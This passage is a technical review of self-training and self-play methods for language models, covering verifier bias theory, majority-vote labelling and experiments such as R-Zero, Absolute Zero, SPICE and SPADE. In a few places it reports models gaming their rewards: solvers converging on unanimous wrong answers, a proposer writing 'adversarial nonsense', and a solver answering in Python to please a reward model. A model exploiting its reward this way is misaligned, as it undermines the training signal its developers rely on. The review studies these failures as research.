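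The gap closes because training removes the mistakes the judge can recognise and leaves the ones it accepts. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) similarly attributes the plateau to models absorbing the signal they use to evaluate answers. The gap would stay open if the judge improved along with the generator, but *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) finds that training a model to answer does not make it a better judge of its answers. Training it to judge does improve its answers, but requires a reliable source of correct judgements.

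Song and colleagues found two ways to widen the gap. One was to have a stronger model judge a given model's answers. The other was to combine several methods of judging. For one 72-billion-parameter model, three methods produced gaps of 2.1 to 2.5 points separately and 3.7 points when an answer had to pass all three. A stronger judge brings in outside information, while combining methods only makes better use of what the model already has.

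### Sharpening

Huang and colleagues describe more exactly what self-judgement can achieve. They define *sharpening* as training a model to give the answers it would rate most highly. In their main case, the rating is the probability the model assigns to a whole answer.

A model doesn't always give its most probable answer, because it writes one token at a time. Suppose it begins with A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time. After A it has ten equally likely continuations, and after B only one. Choosing the likeliest token at each step leads to an answer with a probability of 6%, while the answer that begins with B has a probability of 40%. Finding the most probable answer can be extremely hard, but comparing the probabilities of finished answers is easy. In tests of seven models on six tasks, drawing 50 answers and keeping the most probable one often beat choosing the likeliest token at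 each step. Training on answers selected this way builds the benefit into the model.

The number of samples needed depends on how often the model already gives its favourite answer. Huang and colleagues define a coverage coefficient, the average over questions of

1 / (probability of the model's most likely answer)

and prove that any method that only samples answers and compares their probabilities needs, in the worst case, a number of samples at least roughly proportional to it. If the favourite answer typically has a probability of 1 in 1,000, the loop needs on the order of a thousand samples per question. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual answers can sometimes avoid this cost.

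Sharpening can improve a model, but only until the model nearly always gives the answer it originally rated highest. If that answer is wrong, sharpening makes the model wrong more consistently. Further improvement requires something that changes the ratings.

The model's ratings may also be useless from the start. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, trained a small network to calculate eigenvalues, numbers that describe how a matrix stretches space. Its token-by-token answers were correct to within 1% for 20.2% of matrices. When it generated 50 candidate answers per matrix, at least one was correct for 60.4% of matrices, but picking the candidate with the highest probability under the network gave a correct answer for only 19.2%. An outside check could have tripled the network's score.

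### How a verifier's errors shape the model

Many outside verifiers make mistakes too. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, worked out the consequences for linear regression. The true weights are θ*, and the verifier has its own idea of them, θc. It accepts a generated example (x, y) if y is close enough to the prediction from θc:

|y − x·θc| ≤ r‖x‖ + σc

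Here r controls how strict the verifier is, and σc allows for ordinary noise. The distance between θc and θ* is the verifier's bias. The loop starts with one batch of real data. Each later model trains only on examples from the previous model that the verifier accepted, so the fresh share f is 0 after the first round.

After one round, the expected squared error has three parts. The first is random noise in the generated batch, which shrinks as the batch grows. The second is the first model's random error, which shrinks because the verifier rejects many of the examples that reflect it. The third is a new bias towards the verifier's inaccurate estimate of the weights. A round therefore helps if it reduces random error by more than it adds in bias, which is most likely when the first model had little real data.

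Over many rounds, the verifier takes over. Yi and colleagues prove that, for some constant ρ below 1,

E‖θₖ − θc‖² ≤ ρ²ᵏ · E‖θ₀ − θc‖² + sampling noise

where θₖ is the model after k rounds. If the number of accepted examples per round grows without limit, the noise disappears and the model converges to θc, whatever its starting point. A stricter verifier speeds this up but doesn't change the destination. Without a verifier, nothing pulls the model in any direction.

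In an example with one weight, the true value is 0, the verifier's estimate is 1, and each round halves the model's distance from 1. The table lists the model's error, ignoring noise.

| Starting value | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 1.50 | 1.25 | 1.13 | 1 |
| −1.5 | 1.50 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 1 |

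The model that starts at 3 improves and then plateaus. The one that starts at −1.5 passes close to the truth on its way to the verifier's value, so it improves sharply and then gets worse. The one that starts at 0.5 is already better than the verifier, and every round makes it worse.

With an unbiased verifier, the model keeps improving without fresh data and converges to the true weights. It needs many rounds to do so, because a single round removes only part of the first model's error, however large the batch. But an unbiased verifier in this setting is one whose estimate of the weights is exactly right. The loop transfers that knowledge to the model through yes-or-no answers, much as distillation transfers a teacher's knowledge.

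Yi and colleagues saw the same pattern in neural networks. They trained an image generator on only 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it for 40 rounds on the 10% of its images that a second network, the verifier, rated most realistic. The generator's FID fell quickly and then levelled off, reaching 21.2 at best, compared with 17.6 for a generator trained on 60,000 real digits. The verifier had been trained on those same 60,000 digits, so information from them reached the generator through its ratings. With verifiers trained on less data, the generator stopped improving sooner or got worse.

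They also fine-tuned a 135-million-parameter language model to summarise news, then retrained it for 15 rounds on its own summaries, keeping only the one-eighth that shared the most words with human-written ones. Its score rose in the early rounds and then levelled off. Retraining without this filter produced no clear improvement.

Feng and colleagues reach a more optimistic conclusion about imperfect verifiers. They consider a model that labels examples as one of two classes and gets a fraction p wrong. A verifier keeps correct labels with probability φ and wrong ones with probability ψ. Correct labels outnumber wrong ones among those it keeps if (1 − p)φ is greater than pψ, or

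p < 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

They prove that, with unlimited data, a new model trained on the kept examples matches the best possible classifier if p is below this threshold and always predicts the opposite label if p is above it. A verifier that keeps every correct label and a quarter of the wrong ones works even when the generator is wrong almost 80% of the time.

Feng and colleagues' theorem allows a flawed verifier to produce a perfect model, while Yi and colleagues prove that the verifier's bias sets a limit. The results differ because the two analyses assume different kinds of error. Yi and colleagues point out that Feng and colleagues' analysis treats wrong labels as independent random noise, which a large dataset averages out. Yi and colleagues' verifier is biased in the same direction every round, so more data only makes the model match the verifier more closely. Feng and colleagues' simulations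 suggest a similar problem. When the verifier's representation of the classes was slightly off, training on about 10,000 selected examples worked better than training on more.

A more capable model is not always a better verifier. Feng and colleagues used different models to select from news summaries written by a Llama 2 model. Selection by a Llama 3 model, which wrote better summaries itself, worked about as well as random selection, while selection by Llama 2 produced a model better than the original. The articles came from a larger collection than the one Llama 2 had trained on, so the loop was not closed, and Feng and colleagues credit the gain to the new articles.

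A code executor or a proof checker has no comparable bias on the questions it can decide, so its errors don't limit how far the model can improve. A loop that uses one can still stall if the model never solves the remaining problems or if the proposer stops producing new problems.

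## Self-play experiments without human text

In self-play without human text, a language model writes its own practice problems and trains on its attempts to solve them. The fresh share f is 0, apart from a small seed set in some systems. These loops differ most in how they grade answers, which can be by the solver's own majority vote, a separate reward model or a code executor.

### How a verdict becomes a reward

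Suppose the proposer writes a program that squares a whole number and adds up the digits of the result, and picks 13 as the input. 13² is 169, so the correct output is 1 + 6 + 9 = 16. The solver tries ten times to predict the output. It answers 16 four times, and 7 the other six times because it adds the digits a second time.

*Absolute Zero* runs the program to check the solver's attempts. Each correct attempt earns a reward of 1, and each of the others earns −0.5, the penalty Zhao and colleagues set for a wrong answer in the right format. The solver succeeded 40% of the time, and the proposer earns 1 minus that rate, or 0.6.

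*R-Zero* has no executor. Given the same problem in words, it would treat 7 as correct because it is the most common answer. The six wrong attempts would earn 1 and the four right ones nothing. The proposer's reward depends on p, the share of attempts that match the most common answer:

reward = 1 − 2|p − 1/2|

Here p is 0.6 and the reward is 0.8.

Reinforcement learning then makes the attempts that scored above average more likely. *R-Zero* uses a common method called GRPO, which subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the standard deviation. With the majority vote, each 7 gets +0.82 and each 16 gets −1.22. With the executor's verdicts, each 7 gets −0.82 and each 16 gets +1.22. The same ten attempts would therefore make the model more likely to answer 7 under the majority vote, but 16 under the executor.

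The two proposer rewards also favour different tasks. The reward in *Absolute Zero* is highest for tasks that the solver rarely solves, while the one in *R-Zero* peaks when half the attempts agree. Huang and colleagues chose the *R-Zero* peak because a lower bound on how much the solver can still learn from a question is proportional to p(1 − p), which is largest at one half. But the solver's majority answer is unreliable on questions that split its attempts evenly, so the reward steers the proposer towards questions that are likely to get wrong labels.

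### Majority vote and its decline

In each round of *R-Zero*, the proposer trains for five steps and then writes 8,000 maths questions. The solver answers each question ten times, and only questions with three to seven matching answers enter the training set. The solver then trains on these for 15 steps. The proposer loses reward for questions worded like others in the same batch.

After three rounds of self-play, in which each model trained on its own questions and votes, the average score on seven maths tests rose from 42.6 to 49.1 for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and from 49.2 to 54.7 for an 8-billion-parameter one. In a separate comparison, a few rounds of self-play helped the smaller model nearly as much as human data did. It averaged 49.9 after self-play and 50.5 after training on human-labelled maths problems.

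The next table shows the smaller model's results through a fourth round. Google's Gemini judged the accuracy of the majority answers. In the single-model version, the same weights are used for both roles.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score, two models | 48.1 | 48.4 | 49.1 | 46.5 |
| Correct majority answers, two models | 71% | 56% | 49% | 42% |
| Score, single model | 47.3 | 47.0 | 45.6 | 43.9 |
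| Correct majority answers, single model | 63% | 47% | 33% | 34% |

Most of the gain came in the first round. Another check used 200 questions per round, with reference answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o. In that check, the accuracy of the majority answers fell from 79% to 69% and then 63%. The two checks gave different accuracy levels, but both showed a steep drop. The questions also became harder. The round 1 solver answered 59% of the first round's questions correctly, but only 47% of the third round's.

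Huang and colleagues doubt that bad labels are the main cause of the decline. Label accuracy fell at about the same pace for models of three sizes, yet the models peaked at different times. The 0.6-billion-parameter model peaked in round 1, when 71% of its labels were right, and the 4-billion-parameter model peaked in round 3, when only 49% were. Huang and colleagues suggest that the models may instead be losing variety or amplifying their own biases, as in model collapse.

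The comparison doesn't rule out bad labels as the cause, because a larger model may tolerate more of them. A more direct test would keep the generated questions and replace the majority answers with correct ones. If the scores still fell, the problem would be the questions.

### Repeated questions

*R-Zero* compares questions only within a batch and only by their wording. A puzzle about the heads and legs of chickens and rabbits therefore counts as different from one about the wheels of cars and motorcycles, although the algebra is the same. The proposer can also repeat either puzzle in the next round without losing reward.

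*R-Diverse* attributes much of the decline to such repetition. GPT-4o classified 71% of *R-Zero*'s new questions as duplicates of earlier ones at first, and 84% later. These figures are high partly because GPT-4o was told to count any question that reused an earlier question's technique as a duplicate, and to lean towards "duplicate" when in doubt. Under the same instructions, the figure for *R-Diverse* fell from 59% to 53%.

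*R-Diverse* stores all earlier questions that passed its difficulty filter, and lowers the proposer's reward if a new question is too similar to them. To measure similarity, a separate model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, turns each question into a short Python function that would solve it, using neutral variable names instead of details like apples or rabbits. A second outside model converts the function into a list of numbers, so that similar solutions get similar lists. Old questions also make up 30% of the solver's training set.

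The table gives average scores on the same seven maths tests. Some rows leave out AIME 2025, a competition exam on which the smaller model's score jumped between 2 and 16 from round to round.

| *R-Diverse* | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 42.6 | 49.0 | 50.1 | 50.7 | 51.6 | 52.6 |
| 4 billion, without AIME 2025 | 48.7 | 55.2 | 58.1 | 58.1 | 57.6 | 59.5 |
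| 8 billion | 49.2 | 54.2 | 54.7 | 55.4 | 56.0 | 56.5 |
| 8 billion, without AIME 2025 | 54.6 | 60.9 | 61.4 | 61.7 | 63.0 | 63.8 |

By round five, *R-Zero* was back near its starting score on the 4-billion-parameter model, but on the 8-billion-parameter model it was still above its start, at 53.1. *R-Diverse* rose in every round at both sizes, and the first round produced more than half of the total gain at each size. The smaller model's steady rise after round two depends on the one erratic exam, but the larger model's score rises with or without it.

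*R-Diverse* still uses no outside questions or answers, and a majority vote still supplies the labels. Its outside input is the two extra models, trained on a large amount of existing code, which help determine whether two questions are really different by comparing their solutions. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 52.6 with the full method, 50.5 without this comparison, and 49.6 without the memory. Both of the lower scores are still above *R-Zero*'s best, so the outside models don't account for the whole advantage. At least part of *R-Zero*'s decline therefore came from the design of the loop rather than a lack of outside data.

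### What the early gains consist of

A model can score higher after self-play without having learned to reason better, for instance because it has learned to put its answer where the test expects it. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) included a control for this. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model received a single prompt naming a topic, such as algebra word problems with linear equations. It wrote questions, answered each one four times and learned from the majority answer. It earned a reward of 1 for writing a question if some but not all of the answers agreed. In the control, the reward for answering depended only on using the right format.

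| Test | Start | Format reward only | Majority vote | Majority vote, proposer not trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit multiplication | 79.1% | 82.6% | 94.8% | 93.4% |
| Linear equations | 44.0% | 55.3% | 60.0% | 56.3% |

Learning the format accounted for about 11 of the 16 points gained on linear equations, but less than a quarter of the gain on multiplication, so majority voting can teach a model more than how to format its answers. Training the proposer added little to either score. All these figures are the best results within 100 training steps, averaged over three runs, so they show that the model beat its starting point but not whether it was still improving at the end.

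One generated problem illustrates the weakness of voting. The proposer asked for 384 ÷ (52 × 2) + 7³ − 111. The solver calculated the first term as roughly 3.69, rounded it down to 3 and answered 235, when the correct answer is about 235.69. If the solver had made the same mistake in most of its attempts, the loop would have rewarded the wrong answer. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a loop without outside guidance cannot correct an error the model makes consistently.

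In the programming version, the proposer writes five test cases with each problem, and the solver's reward is the fraction that its program passes. A coding model's score on competition problems rose from 32.0% to 39.1%. Running the tests is a mechanical check, but the model wrote the expected outputs, and some may be wrong. A loop can therefore execute code in every round and still depend on the model to determine the right answer.

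### Open-ended requests and a reward model

Majority voting needs answers that match exactly, so it doesn't work for requests such as "explain how a Montessori classroom differs from a traditional one". *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) instead used a reward model, a network that scores how good a response is. The proposer received a higher reward when the solver's responses scored badly. Both roles used the same 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model.

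GPT-4o compared each trained model's responses with the original model's. Because ties are possible, a model compared with itself would win about a third of the time. The self-play model won 40.6% of comparisons, nearly the same as the 40.9% for a model trained on an existing set of instructions. Self-play starting from that second model raised the win rate to 43.1% but worsened performance on one set of ordinary chatbot requests.

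A proposer rewarded for the solver's failures can earn that reward by writing requests that nobody could answer well. Kuba and colleagues report that some runs degenerated into "adversarial nonsense". With an earlier reward model, the solver learned to answer most requests in Python, whether or not that helped. The researchers then had the original Llama model rate the clarity and usefulness of each exchange on a seven-point scale, and added the rating to both roles' rewards. They say they could then continue training more or less indefinitely. This claim is about stability, and they don't report that the win rate kept rising.

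The loop uses no outside requests, but every round depends on an outside judge. Kuba and colleagues accept that the judge's quality limits how good the model can become, which agrees with the theory of biased verifiers.

### A code executor

The three kinds of task in *Absolute Zero* (predicting an output, finding an input and writing a program) all contribute to its results. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model averaged 46.8 on maths and coding tests after training on all three, but 43.3 after training on output prediction alone.

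Zhao and colleagues ran the loop on several starting models:

| Starting model | Coding | Maths | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 28.5 to 31.6 | 3.4 to 6.8 | 16.0 to 19.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 52.0 to 55.2 | 27.5 to 38.4 | 39.8 to 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3 billion | 51.2 to 54.9 | 18.8 to 26.5 | 35.0 to 40.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion | 56.6 to 61.6 | 23.9 to 39.1 | 40.2 to 50.4 |
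| Qwen2.5-Coder, 14 billion | 60.0 to 63.6 | 20.2 to 43.0 | 40.1 to 53.3 |

The self-play model scored 50.4 overall, an average over two subjects, and beat every comparable 7-billion-parameter model trained on human-written problems. The best of those scored 48.6 after training on 57,000 examples. Training on human-written problems still gave better results on maths alone, where that model scored 41.6 and another, trained on 484,000 examples, scored 45.8, compared with 39.1 for self-play.

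The largest gains were in maths, although self-play used only short Python programs. Because the loop included no maths lessons, the mathematical knowledge behind those scores must have come largely from pre-training on human text. The Llama model, which started with much less skill in code and maths, improved only slightly with the same executor and trivial seed, which also suggests that the gains depended on pre-training. The experiment therefore shows how much a well-prepared model can gain from self-play, but not how far a model could get without human text.

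An executor also does not guarantee better results in the short run. Huang and colleagues compared *R-Zero*, which uses a majority vote, with *Absolute Zero*, which uses an executor, on the Qwen3 models. *R-Zero* scored higher on maths, by 49.1 to 46.4 at 4 billion parameters and 54.7 to 52.7 at 8 billion. *R-Zero* practises on maths questions, and over three rounds this closer match to the tests may have mattered more than the accuracy of the labels.

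Zhao and colleagues also found that after 200 training steps, their 7- and 14-billion-parameter coding models were still improving on tests that resemble the training tasks, while the 3-billion-parameter model seemed to have plateaued.

### Filtering tasks before judging answers

In *Absolute Zero*, the executor filters out unreliable programs and supplies the correct answers for the rest. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) separated these two jobs in *Survive or Collapse* to see which one keeps a loop stable. They call the filter a gate. With the gate on, a task enters the training pool only if its program runs and gives the same output twice. With the gate off, any response in a readable format can enter.

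In one set of experiments, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was trained to predict program outputs. In some runs, the solver's answer was checked against the executor's output. In others, the solver made 16 attempts, and the reward for each attempt was the share of attempts that agreed with it. The proposer always received a higher reward for tasks that the solver failed, but failure was judged against either the executor's output or the output that the proposer had claimed.

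The researchers repeated the experiment with a tiny artificial language that has 15 operators, such as ADD and MAX, and two whole-number variables. Every valid expression in the language has exactly one whole-number result. The model had never seen the language in pre-training.

| Gate | Solver judged by | Proposer's reference | Python | Artificial language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | | 14% | 53% |
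| On | Executor | Executor | 71% | 61% |
| On | Agreement | Executor | 67% | 63% |
| On | Agreement | Own claim | 67% | 60% |
| Off | Executor | Executor | 0.2% | 50% |
| Off | Executor | Own claim | 0.6% | 58% |
| Off | Agreement | Executor | 0.2% | 38% |
| Off | Agreement | Own claim | 0.7% | 18% |

On the Python task, all three runs that used the gate learned, and all four runs without it collapsed, even when the solver learned from true outputs. With the gate, a solver that learned only from agreement did nearly as well as one that learned from true outputs.

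The collapses had different causes. When the solver was rewarded for agreement among its own answers, it learned to give the same answer on every attempt, right or wrong. Within about 200 steps, the agreement reward was close to its maximum and accuracy was close to zero. Training on this reward can't correct the problem, because unanimous wrong answers get the highest possible score.

When the executor judged the answers, the pool filled with programs whose output changes between runs. For example, a program might print an unordered set whose items appear in a different order each time. A sensible prediction could then count as wrong, and the solver could learn nothing from the error.

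This second kind of collapse could not occur in the artificial language, because its expressions always have a stable result. The two ungated runs in which an executor judged the solver stayed near their starting accuracy, while the two agreement runs fell well below it. Pu and colleagues conclude that no reward they tested was sufficient without the gate, but their results support this only for tasks that can be ambiguous. The gains in the artificial language are less certain than those in Python. The test had 150 problems, which gives a standard error of about four points, so a rise from 53% to about 61% is only suggestive.

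When the gate was off and the solver was rewarded for agreement, the loop unexpectedly collapsed sooner with a proposer scored against true outputs than with one scored against its own claims. Pu and colleagues think the better-informed proposer wrote cleaner programs, on which the solver's attempts could agree more easily. Giving the proposer accurate information therefore didn't protect the loop from the solver's bad reward.

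These results help explain why majority voting works in some loops and fails in others. Pu and colleagues describe an analysis by Bingxiang He and others, *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026), which finds that such rewards succeed when the model's initial confidence tends to match correctness and fail otherwise. Pu and colleagues add that the gate determines whether a loop reaches the false consensus. *R-Zero* filters questions by how much the solver's answers agree and has no outside check that a question makes sense. Some of its wrong labels may belong to questions that have no right answer.

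### How strict the gate must be

Pu and colleagues also tested a leaky gate on the Python task. In this test, the solver learned from agreement and the proposer relied on its own claims. The leak rate is the share of failed programs that enter the pool anyway. If half of all proposals fail the check, a 20% leak rate adds one failed program for every five valid ones, and a 40% rate adds two.

Accuracy at predicting outputs was 67.4% with no leak, 66.8% at a 5% leak, 65.1% at 20%, and 0.4% at 40%. Training showed signs of trouble well before accuracy collapsed. A leak of only 5% raised the gap between the solver's agreement reward and its true accuracy on the training tasks from 0.16 to 0.44, on a scale from 0 to 1.

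A developer who watched only the broader average over several kinds of test would have missed the collapse. At the 40% leak, that average was 32.9%, slightly above its starting value of 31.3%, even though the model had almost completely lost the skill it was practising.

For a fixed set of tasks, a theory by Ali Rad and others predicts that noisy checking does harm only when the check accepts bad items more readily than good ones. A gate with a 40% leak still accepts every valid program, so it is far from that point. Pu and colleagues attribute the earlier collapse to feedback, because leaked tasks also change what the proposer writes next.

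They then tried a strict gate for 150 steps followed by a 5% leak. By step 500, accuracy was 48.1%, compared with 68.6% for a run that kept the strict gate. This is puzzling because a 5% leak from the start did almost no damage. Results may vary widely between runs, in which case the exact leak rate at which a loop collapses is also uncertain.

### Running out of new tasks

Even the stable loops stopped improving. In the run that used the executor for everything, the model learned quickly for about 160 steps, while the proposer was still contributing new problems. It then improved more slowly by repeating problems already in the pool, and plateaued at about step 440.

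Late in training with the strict gate, less than 1% of the proposer's output was entering the pool. Pu and colleagues' settings imply 128 proposals per step, so this is roughly one new task per step. Loosening the gate did not help, as the share of proposals entering the pool stayed flat up to a 20% leak and rose only once training had collapsed. Pu and colleagues say the shortage arose because few new tasks were still at a difficulty that suited the solver.

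An executor can verify the output of any program that runs reliably, even one too similar to earlier programs to be worth practising on. Zhao and colleagues therefore showed the proposer some of its earlier tasks and asked for something different. When they used a fixed prompt instead, the average score fell from 46.8 to 43.8, which suggests that the range of tasks matters even when every label is correct.

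Pu and colleagues suggest designing a better sequence of tasks or periodically adding tasks from outside, but they tested neither. Adding outside tasks would raise f above 0. In *R-Diverse*, a memory of past questions reduced repetition without any fresh data. Such a memory might also delay the shortage in an executor-based loop, but it can only steer the proposer away from old problems. The model must still be able to invent new ones of the right difficulty.

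## Self-play experiments that add human text

Several research groups have added human text to self-play loops, as sample questions, documents to build tasks from, or problems to work towards. Comparing these loops with versions that lack the text gives a rough idea of what it contributes.

### A few thousand human questions

R-Few, the method in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, adds human questions to the design of *R-Zero*. Yu and colleagues took the questions from WebInstruct, a set of 232,000 questions and answers collected from the web, using a random 1% in one version and 5% in another. The proposer gets zero to five human questions as examples before it writes a new one. The solver also trains directly on the human items, which are given extra weight. The loop keeps only questions of medium difficulty, both human and generated, and a majority vote still supplies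 the answers to the generated ones.

The table gives average scores on nine maths and general reasoning tests for two Qwen3 models. The last row shows General-Reasoner, a model trained on the full set without self-play.

| Training | Human items | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| *R-Zero* | 0 | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few, 1% | about 2,300 | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, 5% | about 11,600 | 50.7 | 56.7 |
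| Full set | 232,000 | 54.3 | 56.0 |

At each model size, *R-Zero* gained more than half as much as R-Few. For the larger model, the first 2,300 items added 1.4 points and the next 9,300 added 1.6, so the later items helped less on average.

Using 5% of the human data, the larger R-Few model beat General-Reasoner, which used all of it, but this lead comes from a single test. On AMC, a maths competition, R-Few scored 72.3 and General-Reasoner 64.8. On the other eight tests, they averaged 54.8 and 54.9. A tie with so little human data is still a good result, but the smaller R-Few model finished 3.6 points behind.

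Yu and colleagues then removed parts of the method from the 8-billion-parameter version with 5% human data:

| Version | Maths | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Full R-Few | 71.0 | 38.9 |
| Proposer not trained | 68.0 | 37.4 |
| No warm-up on the question format | 69.1 | 37.9 |
| No difficulty filter | 69.1 | 38.1 |
| *R-Zero*, for comparison | 67.6 | 36.3 |

With an untrained proposer, the human items left the model barely ahead of *R-Zero*, so they seem to help much only when the proposer adapts to the solver. The warm-up and the filter also contribute to R-Few's lead, so it doesn't measure the value of the human data alone.

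Yu and colleagues did not run a control that trained a model on the same 11,600 items without self-play, although human data alone produced more than half of the gain in most of Luo and colleagues' comparisons. They also did not test removing the human items from the proposer's prompt while keeping them in the solver's training. That test would show whether the items help mainly as examples for the proposer or as training data for the solver.

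The human examples in R-Few kept the questions varied. In *R-Zero*, which had no human examples, a measure of variety based on pairs of neighbouring words fell from 35 to below 20 within 50 training steps. It rose again later, but only because the questions had become extremely long. With R-Few, both variety and length stayed steady.

### Questions drawn from documents

*SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gave the proposer documents instead of sample questions. The 20,000 documents were a mix of maths pages and general web text. The proposer reads a passage of up to about 6,000 tokens, then writes a question and answer from it. The solver has to answer without seeing the passage. One model plays both roles, but the passage gives the proposer knowledge that the solver may lack.

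One passage gave the diameters of the Sun and the Moon and the distance from the Earth to the Sun. At step 50, the proposer generated a question from it about the Moon's diameter. At step 480, it generated a question about how far an imaginary planet is from its star. The star is the size of the Sun, and the planet's moon, which is as wide as ours and orbits at 374,000 km, exactly covers it. Two objects look equally large if they have the same ratio of diameter to distance, so the answer is 1,391,000 × 374,000 / 3,475, or about 150 million km, which matches the Sun's distance in the passage.

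The solver tries each question eight times. If a share p of the attempts is correct, their variance is p(1 − p), which is never more than 0.25, and the proposer earns

reward = exp(−(p(1 − p) − 0.25)² / 0.02)

This is 1 when four of the eight attempts succeed, 0.82 when two do, 0.37 when one does, and 0.04 when none or all do.

After 640 steps, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's average score on eleven tests had risen from 35.8 to 44.9, compared with 39.5 with *R-Zero* and 40.7 with *Absolute Zero*. The 8-billion-parameter model's average rose from 43.0 to 48.7, about two points more than with either of those methods.

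The best evidence of how much the documents help comes from running the same loop without them. The smaller model scored 40.7 without documents and 43.9 with them. It made about 60% of its gain without any documents. Without a passage, the proposer has to make up both the question and the answer, so the lower score could come from duller questions or from wrong answers.

The proposer's reward mattered about as much as the documents, which help little if the proposer turns them into questions of the wrong difficulty. When Liu and colleagues kept the documents but replaced their reward with the one from *Absolute Zero*, which favours questions that the solver rarely gets right, the average was also 40.7, though the separate maths and general scores imply a figure closer to 42.

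They also tried each kind of document separately. The next table shows the smaller model's averages on seven maths tests and four general ones.

| Training | Maths | General |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.3 | 27.9 |
| *R-Zero*, no documents | 45.0 | 29.9 |
| Maths documents | 53.4 | 29.8 |
| General documents | 44.4 | 37.0 |
| Both | 50.6 | 35.0 |

Maths documents raised the general score no more than *R-Zero* did, and general documents raised the maths score no more than *R-Zero* did. The documents seem to have helped mostly in their own subject, although *R-Zero* is a somewhat different loop, so the match may be partly a coincidence. Yu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they gave R-Few human questions from one subject at a time. The questions usually helped most in that subject, but maths questions helped more widely.

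### Documents and a memory of past tasks

In *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the proposer wrote interactive environments instead of single questions. An environment is a Python program that sets up a situation, responds to each of the solver's actions and awards points. A simple one might be a word-guessing game that marks the correct letters after every guess.

The proposer also writes a hint for each environment, and the solver plays both with and without it. If the hint helps a lot, the task is too hard for the solver for now but within reach. The proposer's reward depends partly on how much the hint helps and partly on whether the solver wins about half of its games without the hint.

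The proposer draws on a pool of 15,000 maths and science documents and on a memory of earlier environments in which the hint made a large difference. The table shows how the scores of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model changed when Liu and colleagues removed these inputs. Each score is an average over eight tests of maths, science, coding and reasoning.

| Version | Documents | Memory | Proposer trained | Score |
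|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | | | 50.2 |
| Full SPADE | Yes | Yes | Yes | 58.3 |
| No documents | No | Yes | Yes | 53.5 |
| No memory | Yes | No | Yes | 53.2 |
| No memory, untrained proposer | Yes | No | No | 40.5 |
| Fixed set written by GPT-5.5 | Yes | No | No | 53.0 |

SPADE produced far less varied environments without documents. By the Vendi score, full SPADE produced about 68 distinct environments per 100 (0.68), and the version without documents produced about 4 (0.04). Late in training, that version wrote the same rotating-maze task 41 times in a row.

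The score of 53.5 doesn't show the worst of this collapse, because the table gives each version's best result during training. The version without documents and the version without memory both peaked near step 111 of 400 and then declined, sometimes falling below the starting model. The maze episode came around step 300. Full SPADE was strongest late in the run, so documents and memory together seem to have made the improvement last longer as well as increased it.

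Removing the memory lowered the score slightly more than removing the documents did (5.1 points compared with 4.8). The two losses add up to 9.9 points, more than the full method's gain of 8.1. Either the two inputs reinforce each other, or a loop with neither would make the model worse than it was at the start. Liu and colleagues did not run that version with a trained proposer.

Varied environments alone were not enough to improve the solver. The version that had documents but no memory, and whose proposer was not trained, matched the full method's diversity score of 0.70 but ended almost ten points below the untrained model. Fewer and fewer of its environments were at a difficulty from which the solver could learn. In full SPADE, by contrast, the share of environments that the solver won between 20% and 80% of the time rose to about a third.

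### Human problems as targets

Running code can show that a task is valid, but not whether anyone needs the skill it teaches. *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (Choi, Kaya and colleagues, 2026) studied a loop in which a proposer puts a bug into a working program and a solver repairs it. Unit tests, which are small automatic checks of a program's behaviour, show whether the bug breaks the program and whether the repair works. When trained with only these tests as feedback, the 7-billion-parameter model first got better at repairing realistic bugs and then got worse, especially on bugs written by people. The proposer had started producing difficult bugs unlike the mistakes that programmers or coding models usually make.

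The researchers then added 900 reference bugs, drawn equally from four sources: bugs that people wrote, faulty model-written programs that people edited, and the failed programs of two models. The solver practised on some of these bugs, and the proposer earned a bonus for writing similar ones. The average repair rate across the four kinds of bug was 25.8% before training, 29.1% with plain self-play and 36.1% with the reference bugs. Using the reference bugs only for the solver's practice gave 29.5%, and only for the proposer's bonus, 30.9%. As few as 50 reference bugs brought an improvement.

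The next table shows how the origin of the reference bugs affected the repair rates, in percent.

| Reference bugs | Human bugs | Human-edited | Qwen's errors | gpt-oss's errors | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.7 | 31.5 | 8.7 | 12.6 | 29.1 |
| Human only | 67.5 | 37.8 | 11.8 | 11.0 | 32.0 |
| Models' only | 65.4 | 41.7 | 13.4 | 17.3 | 34.4 |
| All four kinds | 65.0 | 37.0 | 21.3 | 21.3 | 36.1 |

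Choi and colleagues list averages of 34.4 for human bugs and 32.0 for models' bugs in the two middle rows, but these must be swapped, unless the four individual scores in each row are wrong. With only 127 test programs per source, a gap of two or three points could be chance, but there is no sign here that human bugs work better than models' bugs. The mixture even did better on the two models' errors than a reference set made up entirely of such errors.

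Training with reference bugs also exposed the model to material similar to the test, because both came from the same four sources. On DebugBench, a separate collection of bugs, the model trained with reference bugs repaired 60.3% and the plain self-play model repaired 58.7%. That is an advantage of 1.6 points, compared with 7.0 points on the original test.

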